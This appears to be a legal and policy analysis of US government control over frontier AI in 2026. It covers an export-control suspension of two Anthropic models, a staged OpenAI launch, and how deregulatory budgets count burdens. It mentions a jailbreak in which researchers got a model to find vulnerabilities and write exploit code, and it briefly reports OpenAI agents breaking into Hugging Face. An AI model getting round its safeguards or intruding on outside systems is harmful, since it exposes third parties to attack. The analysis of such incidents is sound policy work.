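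Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Accounts differ on what happened next. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the directive a misunderstanding over a narrow jailbreak, for which the government had supplied only verbal evidence.

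In a letter Anthropic received on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any "foreign person" access, even inside the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

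On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) noted that Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, perhaps because officials could check a list of institutions but not the general public. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

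By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for research.

It is unclear how much danger the directive averted. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If so, the directive kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published no evidence of its own.

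### How an is-informed letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which include a public list of controlled items.

BIS can require a licence for something that isn't on the control list by sending a single company an is-informed letter. The letter is usually confidential and takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has often sent such letters to companies selling semiconductors or chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular customers, and broader public restrictions often follow. The June letter was unusual because it covered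 every foreign national in the world. It was also unusual for the Commerce Secretary to sign a BIS letter.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 744.22 of the regulations, which BIS publishes on its website, applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.
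- Section 4817 of Title 50 of the US Code lets the department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It can use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", in the wording that LegalFix reproduces.

Both grounds have gaps. The first applies to a short list of countries, but Lutnick's letter also covered Canadians and Germans, and he did not identify the military-intelligence use that worried him. The second applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a notice and comment period under the U.S. Code. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking whether the department had followed this process. They also asked what evidence he had, whether other models had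 the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

The letter needed no notice and comment. U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) shows that Congress exempted these export controls from the rulemaking and judicial review sections of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The exemption also covers section 551, which defines a "rule", so whether the letter would otherwise fit that definition makes no practical difference.

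An earlier export statute had a similar exemption, but in it Congress also stated its intent that, where practicable, the public should be able to comment on new export regulations before they took effect, according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*. The corresponding section of the 2018 act omits that statement. It requires the president to notify two congressional committees of proposed amendments to the regulations, but a letter to one company doesn't amend them.

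A company that receives such a letter has few ways to fight it. It can apply for a licence, but section 744.22 sets a presumption of denial. It cannot bring an ordinary APA claim, so it would have to make a narrower argument, such as that the department exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made an argument of this kind in a lawsuit on 23 June. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As a result, no court decided whether the directive was lawful, and Anthropic got its models back by negotiating.

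### Whether a model's answer is an export

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the text goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, but the model's weights stay on the servers. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that the government could be trying to control the weights, the dangerous answers, or any access to the model.

Model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the flaw. It would not affect ordinary users, who never receive the weights.

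Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to the model alone is probably not an export. Under the regulations, a company makes a "deemed export" if it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. On this reading, the department had no authority to cut off foreign users in the United States.

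The essay also answers the argument that access to a model counts as a release because users can extract the model's capabilities by distillation. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that it can run. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model a release.

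BIS's own record also counts against the directive. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of software as outside export control if the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. The vote suggests the House thought BIS lacked this power, although legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about existing law.

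The government's best argument is that Fable 5's answers may themselves be controlled information. Export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 writes working attack code for someone abroad, that answer may qualify, and the user has clearly received it. Once Amazon had got past the safeguards, officials could not be sure which answers the classifiers would stop, so they could justify closing the whole service to foreigners until Anthropic fixed the problem.

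In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless finds the government's case persuasive. She calls a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative move because it stops the export first and leaves the technical dispute for later. Distillation adds to the argument for speed, since someone who has trained a copy on a model's answers still has that copy after the service closes.

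But Lutnick's letter did not rest on this argument. He restricted the models rather than particular answers, and he named no controlled item that the answers would help someone develop or use. The argument is also weaker if, as Anthropic claimed, the same answers were available from models that the government did not restrict. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" before the letter became public. The later analyses make the claim about access look weak, but a judge might still have hesitated to overrule officials on national security.

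### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI launched its next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. OpenAI did not get an export-control letter. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, OpenAI started with "a small group of trusted partners" and told the government who they were.

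OpenAI presented this as voluntary cooperation but said such a process should not become the long-term default. It had concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its own safety framework, though it also cited the model's large advance in capability as a reason for a phased release. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the first users were customers the government had approved and that, by OpenAI's account, the company supplied names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI's post mentions only sharing the names, so it is unclear whether officials formally approved each customer.

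The figure of about 20 partners and the harshest descriptions of the process both come from a Politico report relayed by The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). An unnamed senior executive called the process "a de facto European-style licensing regime", and an unnamed adviser said companies were afraid to press the White House for clarity. Outsiders cannot check how widely the industry shared these views. The comparison with Europe is also inaccurate, because the EU AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get permission before release.

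Some people criticized the process on the record. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, said there was "a real need for a formal process". Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, called the administration's concerns legitimate but thought the administration was probably overreacting.

OpenAI soon announced a wide release. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). He had reason to stay on good terms with officials who would see his next model, so his praise is weak evidence too. The public record does not show what would have happened if the company had refused, but OpenAI's managers knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

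### Whether regulation has to be general

For the June letter, the answer to two of the five questions is clearly yes, because Anthropic had a legal duty and could have faced criminal charges for breaking it. The immediate standard was also clear, as the company had to keep foreign nationals out unless it had a licence. But no one could tell from the letter how secure a model had to be for the government to lift the restriction. The letter applied only to Anthropic, and officials checked compliance through talks and tests of the new safeguards.

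Lutnick's export-control letter took a model off the market within hours, making it more forceful than any of the disclosure laws. California can seek a fine from a developer that breaks its disclosure law, but the law doesn't give the state power to take a model off the market.

The letter was not a "regulation" under Executive Order 12866 because it lacked general applicability. If BIS published a control on all models with certain cyber capabilities, it would normally have to submit the rule for White House review. A government can therefore minimize procedural requirements by restricting one company at a time.

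In regulatory theory, a measure can bind a single firm and still be regulation. For example, a public commission that sets prices for a region's only electricity company is regulating it. The commission publishes a standard, examines the company's accounts and revisits the prices year after year. Selznick and Black both require regulation to be sustained, but not to apply to a whole class.

Whether control is lawlike depends more on generality, which the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller put first among his eight requirements for a legal system in *The Morality of Law* (1964). A licence for a nuclear reactor binds one operator, but the next applicant can read the same criteria and learn what it must do. Other developers could learn from the June letter only that the government was willing to act, not whether their own models were safe enough to release.

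The 12 June letter on its own was closer to an emergency recall than to regulation. By July, however, Anthropic had promised to work with government officials on standards and releases for its models, and OpenAI had limited a launch at their request. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned that such actions can accumulate until the precedents work like a rule, before anyone decides to write one. Two cases are weak evidence of an industry-wide rule, and the government reportedly had no plans to send similar letters to other developers. But it had kept control over Anthropic and was gathering information and correcting what it found, so it was regulating at least that company in the broad sense.

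### Ad hoc control compared with published rules

Executives told Politico that case-by-case control was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in Biden's Commerce Department, called it "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". This proved too pessimistic, since Fable 5 was back within days and OpenAI announced the wide release of Sol by early July.

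Ad hoc control may even cause less delay on average than a published rule. Suppose that a rule made every developer wait 30 days before releasing a model, while ad hoc control carried a one in five chance of an 18-day shutdown. The expected delay under ad hoc control would be 3.6 days, about an eighth of the delay under the rule. The one in five chance is invented, but the comparison shows that a predictable rule can easily delay companies more than an unpredictable official does.

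But the average doesn't reflect when the delay comes. A developer that knows about a 30-day wait can plan its launch around it, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that was already available. According to its June statement, hundreds of millions of people could use the product, and other companies had built it into their own. Legion said Fable 5 was integral to its platform. Anthropic had let the government test the model before release, but this did not prevent the recall.

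Even companies that never receive a letter have to prepare for one. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) identified uncertainty as a central industry concern, since companies without clear rules may have to deal with personalities and politics.

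Foreign customers may also turn to other suppliers. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, recalls that strict American controls on products such as night-vision equipment and communications satellites encouraged other countries to develop alternatives. A published rule that was too strict would have the same effect. But a foreign customer may find it harder to rely on a service that can be withdrawn without warning than on one whose restrictions are known in advance.

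Export controls aimed at one company can also look like retaliation. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls. The controls may still have been an honest response to Amazon's finding, but a company that suspects a grudge may spend more on lobbying than on safeguards.

Defenders of case-by-case power can reply that there was no time to write a rule. The directive came three days after the models' release, whereas notice and comment usually takes months. Officials might also have struggled to write a useful rule, because nobody had an agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic acknowledged this after the dispute and proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are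 to find.

A rule would also have to specify when a government can restrict a model, which the letter left open. Hoefer distinguishes between restricting a model only if it gives adversaries something they cannot already get and restricting any model with a sensitive capability. The first approach keeps controls rare, but officials have to know what every other model can do. The second is easier to apply and lets officials act before a capability spreads, but nearly every frontier model has some capability that someone could call sensitive. A badly chosen rule could hold back the whole industry, while a mistaken letter affects one company and officials can reverse it with another letter.

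An emergency power can be fast and still require officials to state their reasons. When the US aviation regulator finds an urgent defect in a type of aircraft, it can issue an emergency directive without waiting for public comments. The directive identifies the defect and the required action, and applies to every aircraft of that type. Cyber officials may have to withhold some details from the public to avoid helping attackers, but they could give those details to the company in confidence and publish the general standard.

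Export law lets BIS follow an emergency letter with a published rule. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS knows which technical features concern it, it could publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet classified elsewhere. Every developer could then see the threshold. BIS would still have to show that it has authority over remote access, because a published control could not give it that authority.

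In August the administration chose a voluntary framework instead. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to government reviews of frontier models at a White House meeting, but officials did not plan to publish the terms, according to Fortune (2026). The companies at the meeting may now find the process more predictable, but uninvited developers and the companies' customers still have no published terms to base their plans on.

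## How deregulatory policy counts burdens

The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 disrupted Anthropic's business and its customers' work, but the federal government's count of regulatory burdens probably doesn't include it. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has measured its deregulation with a budget for regulatory costs. A much older law, the Paperwork Reduction Act, requires agencies to estimate the hours people spend answering their questions. A demand on AI developers can be expensive without being included in either measure.

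### Ten repeals for each new regulation

Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), on 31 January 2025. It requires an agency to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever it proposes or issues a new one. In Trump's first term, the requirement was two. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) calls the ratio an escalation and says the administration pursued deregulation most directly through such procedural limits.

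The order also required the net cost of each agency's new and repealed regulations to be "significantly less than zero" in fiscal year 2025. For later years, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office that includes OIRA, sets how much cost each agency may add or must cut.

An agency has to meet both targets, the number of repeals and the savings. To issue a rule that costs companies $150 million, it needs ten repeals that together save at least $150 million. If they save $200 million, it can bank the extra $50 million for a later rule. A whole cabinet department counts as one agency, so the Commerce Department could offset a new rule on AI models with repeals by its fisheries service. AI developers would then have a new rule to follow even though the department's total had fallen.

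In the order, Trump defined "regulation" much more broadly than it is defined in Executive Order 12866, which covers only general statements with the force of law. He took the opening words of his definition almost unchanged from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), including "general or particular applicability", so a statement to one company can qualify. He then added memoranda, administrative orders, guidance documents, policy statements and interagency agreements, whether or not the agency had followed the APA.

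The order also excludes regulations on military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs and immigration functions, and on an agency's own organization and staff. The OMB director must exempt any regulation that imposes minimal costs on the private sector, or that the White House chief of staff or the deputy chief of staff for policy asks him to exempt. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Wiles could therefore keep almost any AI regulation from being counted by asking the OMB director to exempt it.

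### What OMB actually counts

OMB narrowed the definition two months later. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, told agencies to count a new regulation only if it was final, had costs above zero and was "significant" under Executive Order 12866. Guidance documents count on similar terms if OIRA has reviewed them. An administrative order counts if it works like a significant rule or significant guidance. Speeches, press materials and most warning letters do not count as significant guidance.

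Repeals do not have to be significant to count. An agency can earn credit for simplifying a form, but a minor rule that adds a question to another form may not count against it. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, called the guidance on Trump's first-term order "decidedly asymmetrical" for similar reasons, noting that small actions make up the vast majority of what agencies do. Readers can check that Clark's text has the same asymmetry. Clark did tell agencies not to split up repeals just to improve their ratio, and said OIRA might withhold credit if they did.

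The national security exclusion could have covered almost every federal demand on frontier developers, since officials usually justify these demands by citing the danger of cyberattacks, weapons or foreign theft. Clark set two conditions for using it. First, the agency's analysis must show that better national or homeland security is the regulation's main direct benefit. Second, OIRA and the agency must agree that a binding rule qualifies for the APA's "good cause" exception from notice and comment. For guidance and other non-binding regulations, they must instead agree that applying Trump's order would be impracticable or against the public interest.

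The condition on good cause gives an agency short of repeals a reason to prefer the procedure in which companies have less say. Suppose the Commerce Department wants to set a security standard for model weights. If it has time to consult the public, it will struggle to show good cause for skipping the consultation, so the rule will probably count and the department will need ten repeals. If it issues the same rule as an emergency measure, the rule may not count.

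The table shows how the order and the guidance apply to some of the demands on AI developers and DNA buyers. The second column does not account for the exclusions.

| Demand | Does it fit the order's general wording? | Would OMB count it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Force's October demand for incident reports | Yes, if the Force is an agency | Probably not, because it was a press statement |
| The October practices on incidents | Yes, as guidance | Only if OIRA reviewed them as significant and found a cost |
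| The June letter to Anthropic | Yes, as a statement of particular applicability | Probably not, on national security grounds |
| The 2026 policy on synthetic DNA | Yes | Possibly, because new grant conditions can count |
| California's SB 53 | No, because a state made it | No |

The incident-response practices are the clearest case of a regulation that may add nothing to the count. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, from technical controls to public reporting. The ninth is to notify the government. The agencies issued the document to influence what companies do in future, so it is a regulation under the order's general wording. A developer that follows it may have to buy monitoring software, hire people to watch the results and keep far more data. Unless OIRA treated the document as significant, the official count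 puts these costs at zero.

The DNA policy shows that deregulatory policy can also count requirements that the APA's procedures don't cover. Grants are exempt from notice and comment, but Clark wrote that new grant conditions may need offsets if they impose more than minimal costs. The White House could still claim the security exclusion.

The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so an AI developer could not overturn a rule by showing that the agency had missed the ratio by repealing only nine others. An agency that misses its target must send the OMB director a plan for catching up.

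### Counting hours under the Paperwork Reduction Act

Congress passed the Paperwork Reduction Act in 1980 and rewrote it in 1995. The Act applies when a federal agency makes a "collection of information", which broadly means asking identical questions of ten or more persons, including companies, outside the federal government, or imposing identical reporting or record-keeping requirements on them. A duty to disclose information to the public also counts, so the Act would cover a federal agency's rule that made developers publish safety frameworks.

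OMB's rules for applying the Act also cover voluntary requests, so a standard questionnaire can need clearance even if no recipient has to answer it. This makes the Act unusually relevant to an administration that prefers to ask AI companies for cooperation.

Before collecting the information, the agency normally publishes a notice and takes comments for 60 days. It then sends its plan to OIRA, which allows another 30 days for comments. If OIRA approves, it assigns a control number that is valid for up to three years. Without a valid number, the government generally cannot penalize anyone for failing to provide the information.

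The agency must estimate the burden in hours. It multiplies the number of respondents by the number of responses each gives in a year and by the time each response takes. That time includes reading instructions, finding records and checking answers. If 12 developers each file four reports a year and each report takes 50 hours, the burden is 2,400 hours a year.

The agency estimates how much work its plan will require of others, and a low estimate makes the plan easier to defend. Companies can correct the estimate in their comments, but they have an interest in a high one.

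### A request to the Accord's six signatories

Suppose the Super Intelligence Force sends the same 20 questions about AI incidents to the six companies that signed the White House Accord. The Act might seem not to apply, because there are fewer than ten companies.

OMB presumes that a request involves at least ten persons if it goes to all or a substantial majority of an industry. Whether six companies are a substantial majority depends on how the industry is defined, since they may be most of the American companies that train frontier models but are a tiny share of all companies that develop AI. The Force could also try to rebut the presumption by showing that fewer than ten companies would have to answer.

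OMB's rules also count independent organizations to which the first recipients are likely to forward the questions. If the Force's questions concern the outside audits promised in the Accord, and each company forwards them to a different auditor, the request involves 12 organizations. Separately incorporated subsidiaries can raise the number.

Officials could stay outside the Act by asking each company different questions. The Act also exempts investigations of particular companies and the conduct of intelligence activities. A system for companies to report their own accidents does not become an intelligence activity just because an intelligence official is in charge, though the Force, whose chair is the Director of National Intelligence, might be tempted to claim that exemption.

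Stan reported that the Force aimed its real October demand at "all SI companies", which is far more than ten. The Force had no standard form in October, but a uniform duty to report may be enough. Its better defence would therefore be that it is not an agency.

The Act defines an agency as an executive department, an independent regulatory agency or another "establishment in the executive branch", including the Executive Office of the President. Clark adopted this definition for the ten-for-one order, with a few adjustments for particular bodies. So if the Force is not an agency, neither count includes its demands.

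Courts have read very similar words in the Freedom of Information Act to exclude bodies that only advise and assist the president. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), a federal appeals court considered President Ronald Reagan's Task Force on Regulatory Relief, a group of senior officials chaired by the vice president. The court asked how close the group was to the president, whether it had its own structure and how much authority it held, and decided that it was not an agency.

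The Super Intelligence Force looks similar, since its leaders answer to the president and have no statutory authority as a group. But acting in the Force's own name, the leaders told companies what they must do, which is more than advising the president. A court would probably still follow *Meyer*, though that case concerned a different statute.

The result may depend on who receives the reports. If the Defense or Commerce Department runs the reporting system that Emil Michael is designing, an agency will be collecting the information, even if the system is called the Force's project. If companies instead call someone at the White House, no one may ever estimate the hours that reporting takes.

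### The reporting rule proposed in 2024

The Commerce Department has already estimated the burden of a reporting requirement for frontier developers. On 11 September 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed quarterly reports on advanced models and large computing clusters (Federal Register, 2024).

BIS relied on the legal authority of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. BIS argued that makers of aircraft, missiles and intelligence equipment were starting to depend on AI models, so the government needed to know which models existed and whether they were safe, reliable and secure. It had already sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified.

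The rule would have applied to anyone who planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations within the next six months. It would also have applied to owners of computing clusters with fast internal networks that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed.

The reporting process had four steps:

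1. The company would email BIS each quarter to say whether it was carrying out or planning any covered activity.
2. BIS would send questions. They had to cover training and how the company protected it, who held the model's weights and how they secured them, the results of red-teaming, and other information on safety or national security.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven more for each round of clarifying questions.
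4. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this every quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

BIS would have kept the answers confidential. The proposal neither let the agency block a model nor required developers to wait for a response from the agency before release.

BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies passed the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It put the total burden on new respondents at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter, which is about a week's work for two people. BIS did not show how long each question would take, and it reserved the right to ask about other topics, so outsiders could not easily check the figure.

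BIS also planned to use its existing control number for surveys of defence-related industries rather than seek a new paperwork clearance. It said the extra 5,000 hours did not require a change to the burden estimate for that broader clearance. The official total for those surveys would therefore not have shown that AI developers had a new duty.

CCIA (2024), a technology industry trade association, objected that quarterly reports were too heavy a burden and asked for reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer follow-up questions. It represents companies that would have to comply, but it also argued that BIS would have to review a large amount of information quickly. Annual reports would save work for both companies and BIS, but officials would receive the information later, perhaps months after a company had trained and released a model.

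BIS never issued a final rule. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order in January 2025 removed the instruction to write one. If the department revived the proposal now, it would probably have to repeal ten existing rules. BIS had classified the proposal as significant, and it would have trouble claiming good cause to skip a consultation it had already held.

### Cost estimates for state and European laws

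Estimates of what AI laws cost vary enormously because they use different baselines. In the best-known dispute, over the proposed EU AI Act, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally sceptical of strict technology rules, estimated in 2021 that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The estimate relied partly on a study for the European Commission, which had found that compliance might add up to 17 per cent to the cost of an AI system.

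Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study objected that the think tank had misused their number. The 17 per cent figure applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small part of the market, and only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work. The researchers had an interest too, since they were defending their own work for the body that had proposed the law, but their objection to the method is sound. Neither figure applies to frontier developers, because both concern systems for uses such as hiring and credit, and lawmakers added the duties on general-purpose models later.

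The baseline matters just as much for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The main developers already published safety frameworks, so their extra costs come mostly from having lawyers check each promise, summarizing internal risks, reporting incidents and providing a reporting channel for employees. A company that has just passed $500 million in revenue and has no framework must build one from scratch. An estimate that attributes the whole cost of safety testing to the law will be far too high for the main developers, while assuming that everyone already complies will make it too low for companies without a framework.

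### Paperwork compared with delay

Time spent on forms may be a small part of what a requirement costs a company. An illustration separates that time from the other costs, using BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours and assumed values for the other inputs.

| Burden | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One year of paperwork for all companies under the 2024 proposal | 5,000 hours × $100 an hour | $0.5 million |
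| One 30-day delay to a product that earns $1 billion a year | $1 billion × 30 ÷ 365 | About $82 million in deferred sales |

One delay to one product costs about 160 times as much as a year of paperwork for the whole group. Even if the reports took ten times as long as BIS expected and each hour cost $300, the paperwork would come to $15 million, less than a fifth of the deferred sales.

Deferring sales costs a company less than the value of those sales. If the product earns the same billion dollars a month later, the company mainly loses the use of the money for a month, which is worth about $6 million at an interest rate of 7 per cent a year. If a newer model will replace the product on a fixed date, the company loses the month's sales for good but avoids the cost of serving those customers. If that cost is 40 cents for every dollar of sales, the loss is about $49 million. Some of those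 customers will meanwhile pay a competitor, so the economy as a whole loses much less than the company does.

A 30-day review need not delay a release by 30 days. If a developer would have spent 25 of the June framework's 30 days on its own final tests, the review delays release by only five days and defers about $14 million in sales. If the developer's tests take longer than the review, the review causes no delay unless officials find a problem.

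Neither federal count handles delay well. The Paperwork Reduction Act covers the resources people use to produce and supply information, so delaying a model's release while officials read the answers adds no burden hours. The ten-for-one order can cover delay in principle. When an agency lifts a restriction, Clark tells it to count the full value of the activity that the restriction had prevented, including the gains to customers. But OMB makes this calculation only for actions that enter its count, and a voluntary framework may never do so. Officials are therefore least likely to have to estimate the cost of delay, which is the expensive part of the government demand in this illustration.

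### What the counts leave out

The cost allowance in the ten-for-one order does not count benefits. Clark reminds agencies that Executive Order 12866 still requires them to weigh benefits against costs, so benefits can justify a rule, but they do not lower its cost in the regulatory budget. If a security rule costs developers $10 million and prevents $100 million in thefts, the agency still has to find $10 million in savings elsewhere.

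The method for repeals is just as one-sided. Suppose a safety rule costs companies $10 million a year and saves $30 million in medical bills. Agencies have traditionally treated the medical savings as a benefit rather than a reduction in cost. If an agency repeals the rule, Clark's guidance lets it claim the $10 million as a saving without subtracting the extra medical bills, although it must still consider those bills when deciding whether to repeal.

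A simple calculation shows why the missing benefits matter for AI. Suppose a reporting rule's only purpose is to prevent an accident that would cost $1 billion. Paperwork that costs $0.5 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the accident by one in 2,000. A delay that really cost $82 million would have to lower the chance by about one in 12. Nobody has good data on how much either would help, but justifying the paperwork takes much weaker evidence than justifying the delay.

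Uncertainty is also hard to count. An agency can estimate the cost of following a known instruction, such as filing a quarterly report, much more easily than what companies spend preparing for an export-control letter that may never come. Trump acknowledged part of this problem in the order's opening section, complaining that informal guidance increased "the risk of costs of non-compliance". Clark asks agencies to identify costs that they cannot express in money, but leaves their weight to be settled case by case.

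The counts also omit the costs to others when the government requires nothing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had done nothing to cause the attack. A security standard for test environments might have prevented it, and OMB would have recorded OpenAI's cost of complying. Without the standard, the regulatory budget showed no cost, even though Hugging Face bore the cost of the break-in.

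## Whether these requirements fit a deregulatory policy

An agency can meet its repeal target while AI developers face new demands, so the official count doesn't show whether those demands fit the administration's policy. The Super Intelligence Force is tasked with both limiting regulation and making demands of developers. On 4 October 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) relayed a report that the Force would guard against too much regulation of AI. Five days later, its leaders told AI companies that they had to report incidents.

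### The charge of inconsistency

The charge has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To deregulate is to make fewer binding demands on companies.
2. Requirements to disclose information, secure models or buy screened DNA are binding demands.
3. So a government that imposes these requirements is not deregulating.

A policy of fewer rules doesn't rule out these requirements, because a government can add one rule while it drops ten. They would conflict with a policy of no new rules, but Trump has never promised that, and even his ten-for-one order allows a new rule if the agency repeals enough old ones.

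The critic could instead count only demands on frontier AI. The federal government had few of these to repeal. Trump revoked the order behind Biden's reporting duty, and his Commerce Department withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. Since then his administration has made Anthropic seek a licence for two models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department also issued an interim rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Whether the total has gone up or down depends on how much weight one gives to the Anthropic order, which lasted 18 days and applied to only one company.

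Only some of these requirements are binding. Universities with life-science grants must buy from certified DNA suppliers, but no developer has to join the June testing framework. Officials rely on this distinction. Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that a Justice Department memo of 3 December "creates no new legal obligations". A critic can answer that a demand may be regulation in the broad sense whatever its legal form. In that sense, the charge that these requirements conflict with a deregulatory policy applies to the DNA policy and the government's dealings with Anthropic, but much less to the Accord.

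### Security as a separate matter

One reply is that deregulation was never meant to cover security. Someone can want to abolish licences for hairdressers and still support laws against espionage. Trump's deregulation order excludes national security regulations, and the Justice Department made a similar distinction when it set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force. According to the law firm Bracewell, the founding memorandum directs the task force to protect against misuse of AI by foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters. The memorandum also calls for policies that avoid "burdensome regulation".

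An exemption for security measures can defeat a deregulatory policy, because nearly every demand on frontier developers has a security rationale. If security measures never count as regulation, a government could require a licence for every frontier model and still say it was deregulating.

The administration's record also counts against this reply. Biden's officials justified both their reporting proposal and the Diffusion Rule on national security grounds. Trump's officials abandoned the proposal and rescinded the rule, partly because of the burden on companies. If they also thought the Diffusion Rule was bad security policy, they were still weighing a security measure's benefits against its costs, as governments are supposed to do with any regulation.

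Some libertarian supporters of deregulation also reject the exemption, because they think government power most needs limits in national security. *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), from the libertarian Reason Foundation's magazine *Reason*, calls it "dangerous and counterproductive" to slow AI with regulation or to hand control of it to the government. Its main example is the Pentagon's attempt to make Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

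When the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed them but said the country also needed some regulation.

A narrower exemption would be easier to justify. Officials would have to name the danger, show that the measure reduces it, and treat all companies with similar models alike. A rule requiring companies to protect the weights of a model that can write attack code would probably qualify. A duty to report 20 incomplete visa forms is harder to present as national defence, although the same failure in a more capable model might do serious damage.

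### Light rules in place of heavier ones

Another reply, found in Emil Michael's warning about "535 legislators", is that a light federal framework now may prevent a much more burdensome one later. Londono (2026) made a related argument in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, ten days after the midterm elections. He thought many members of the new Congress wanted "heavy-handed AI regulation", but that a likely veto left room for "light-touch regulation". Under Dean Ball's plan for private certification, developers would make a similar trade, accepting oversight in return for protection from some lawsuits.

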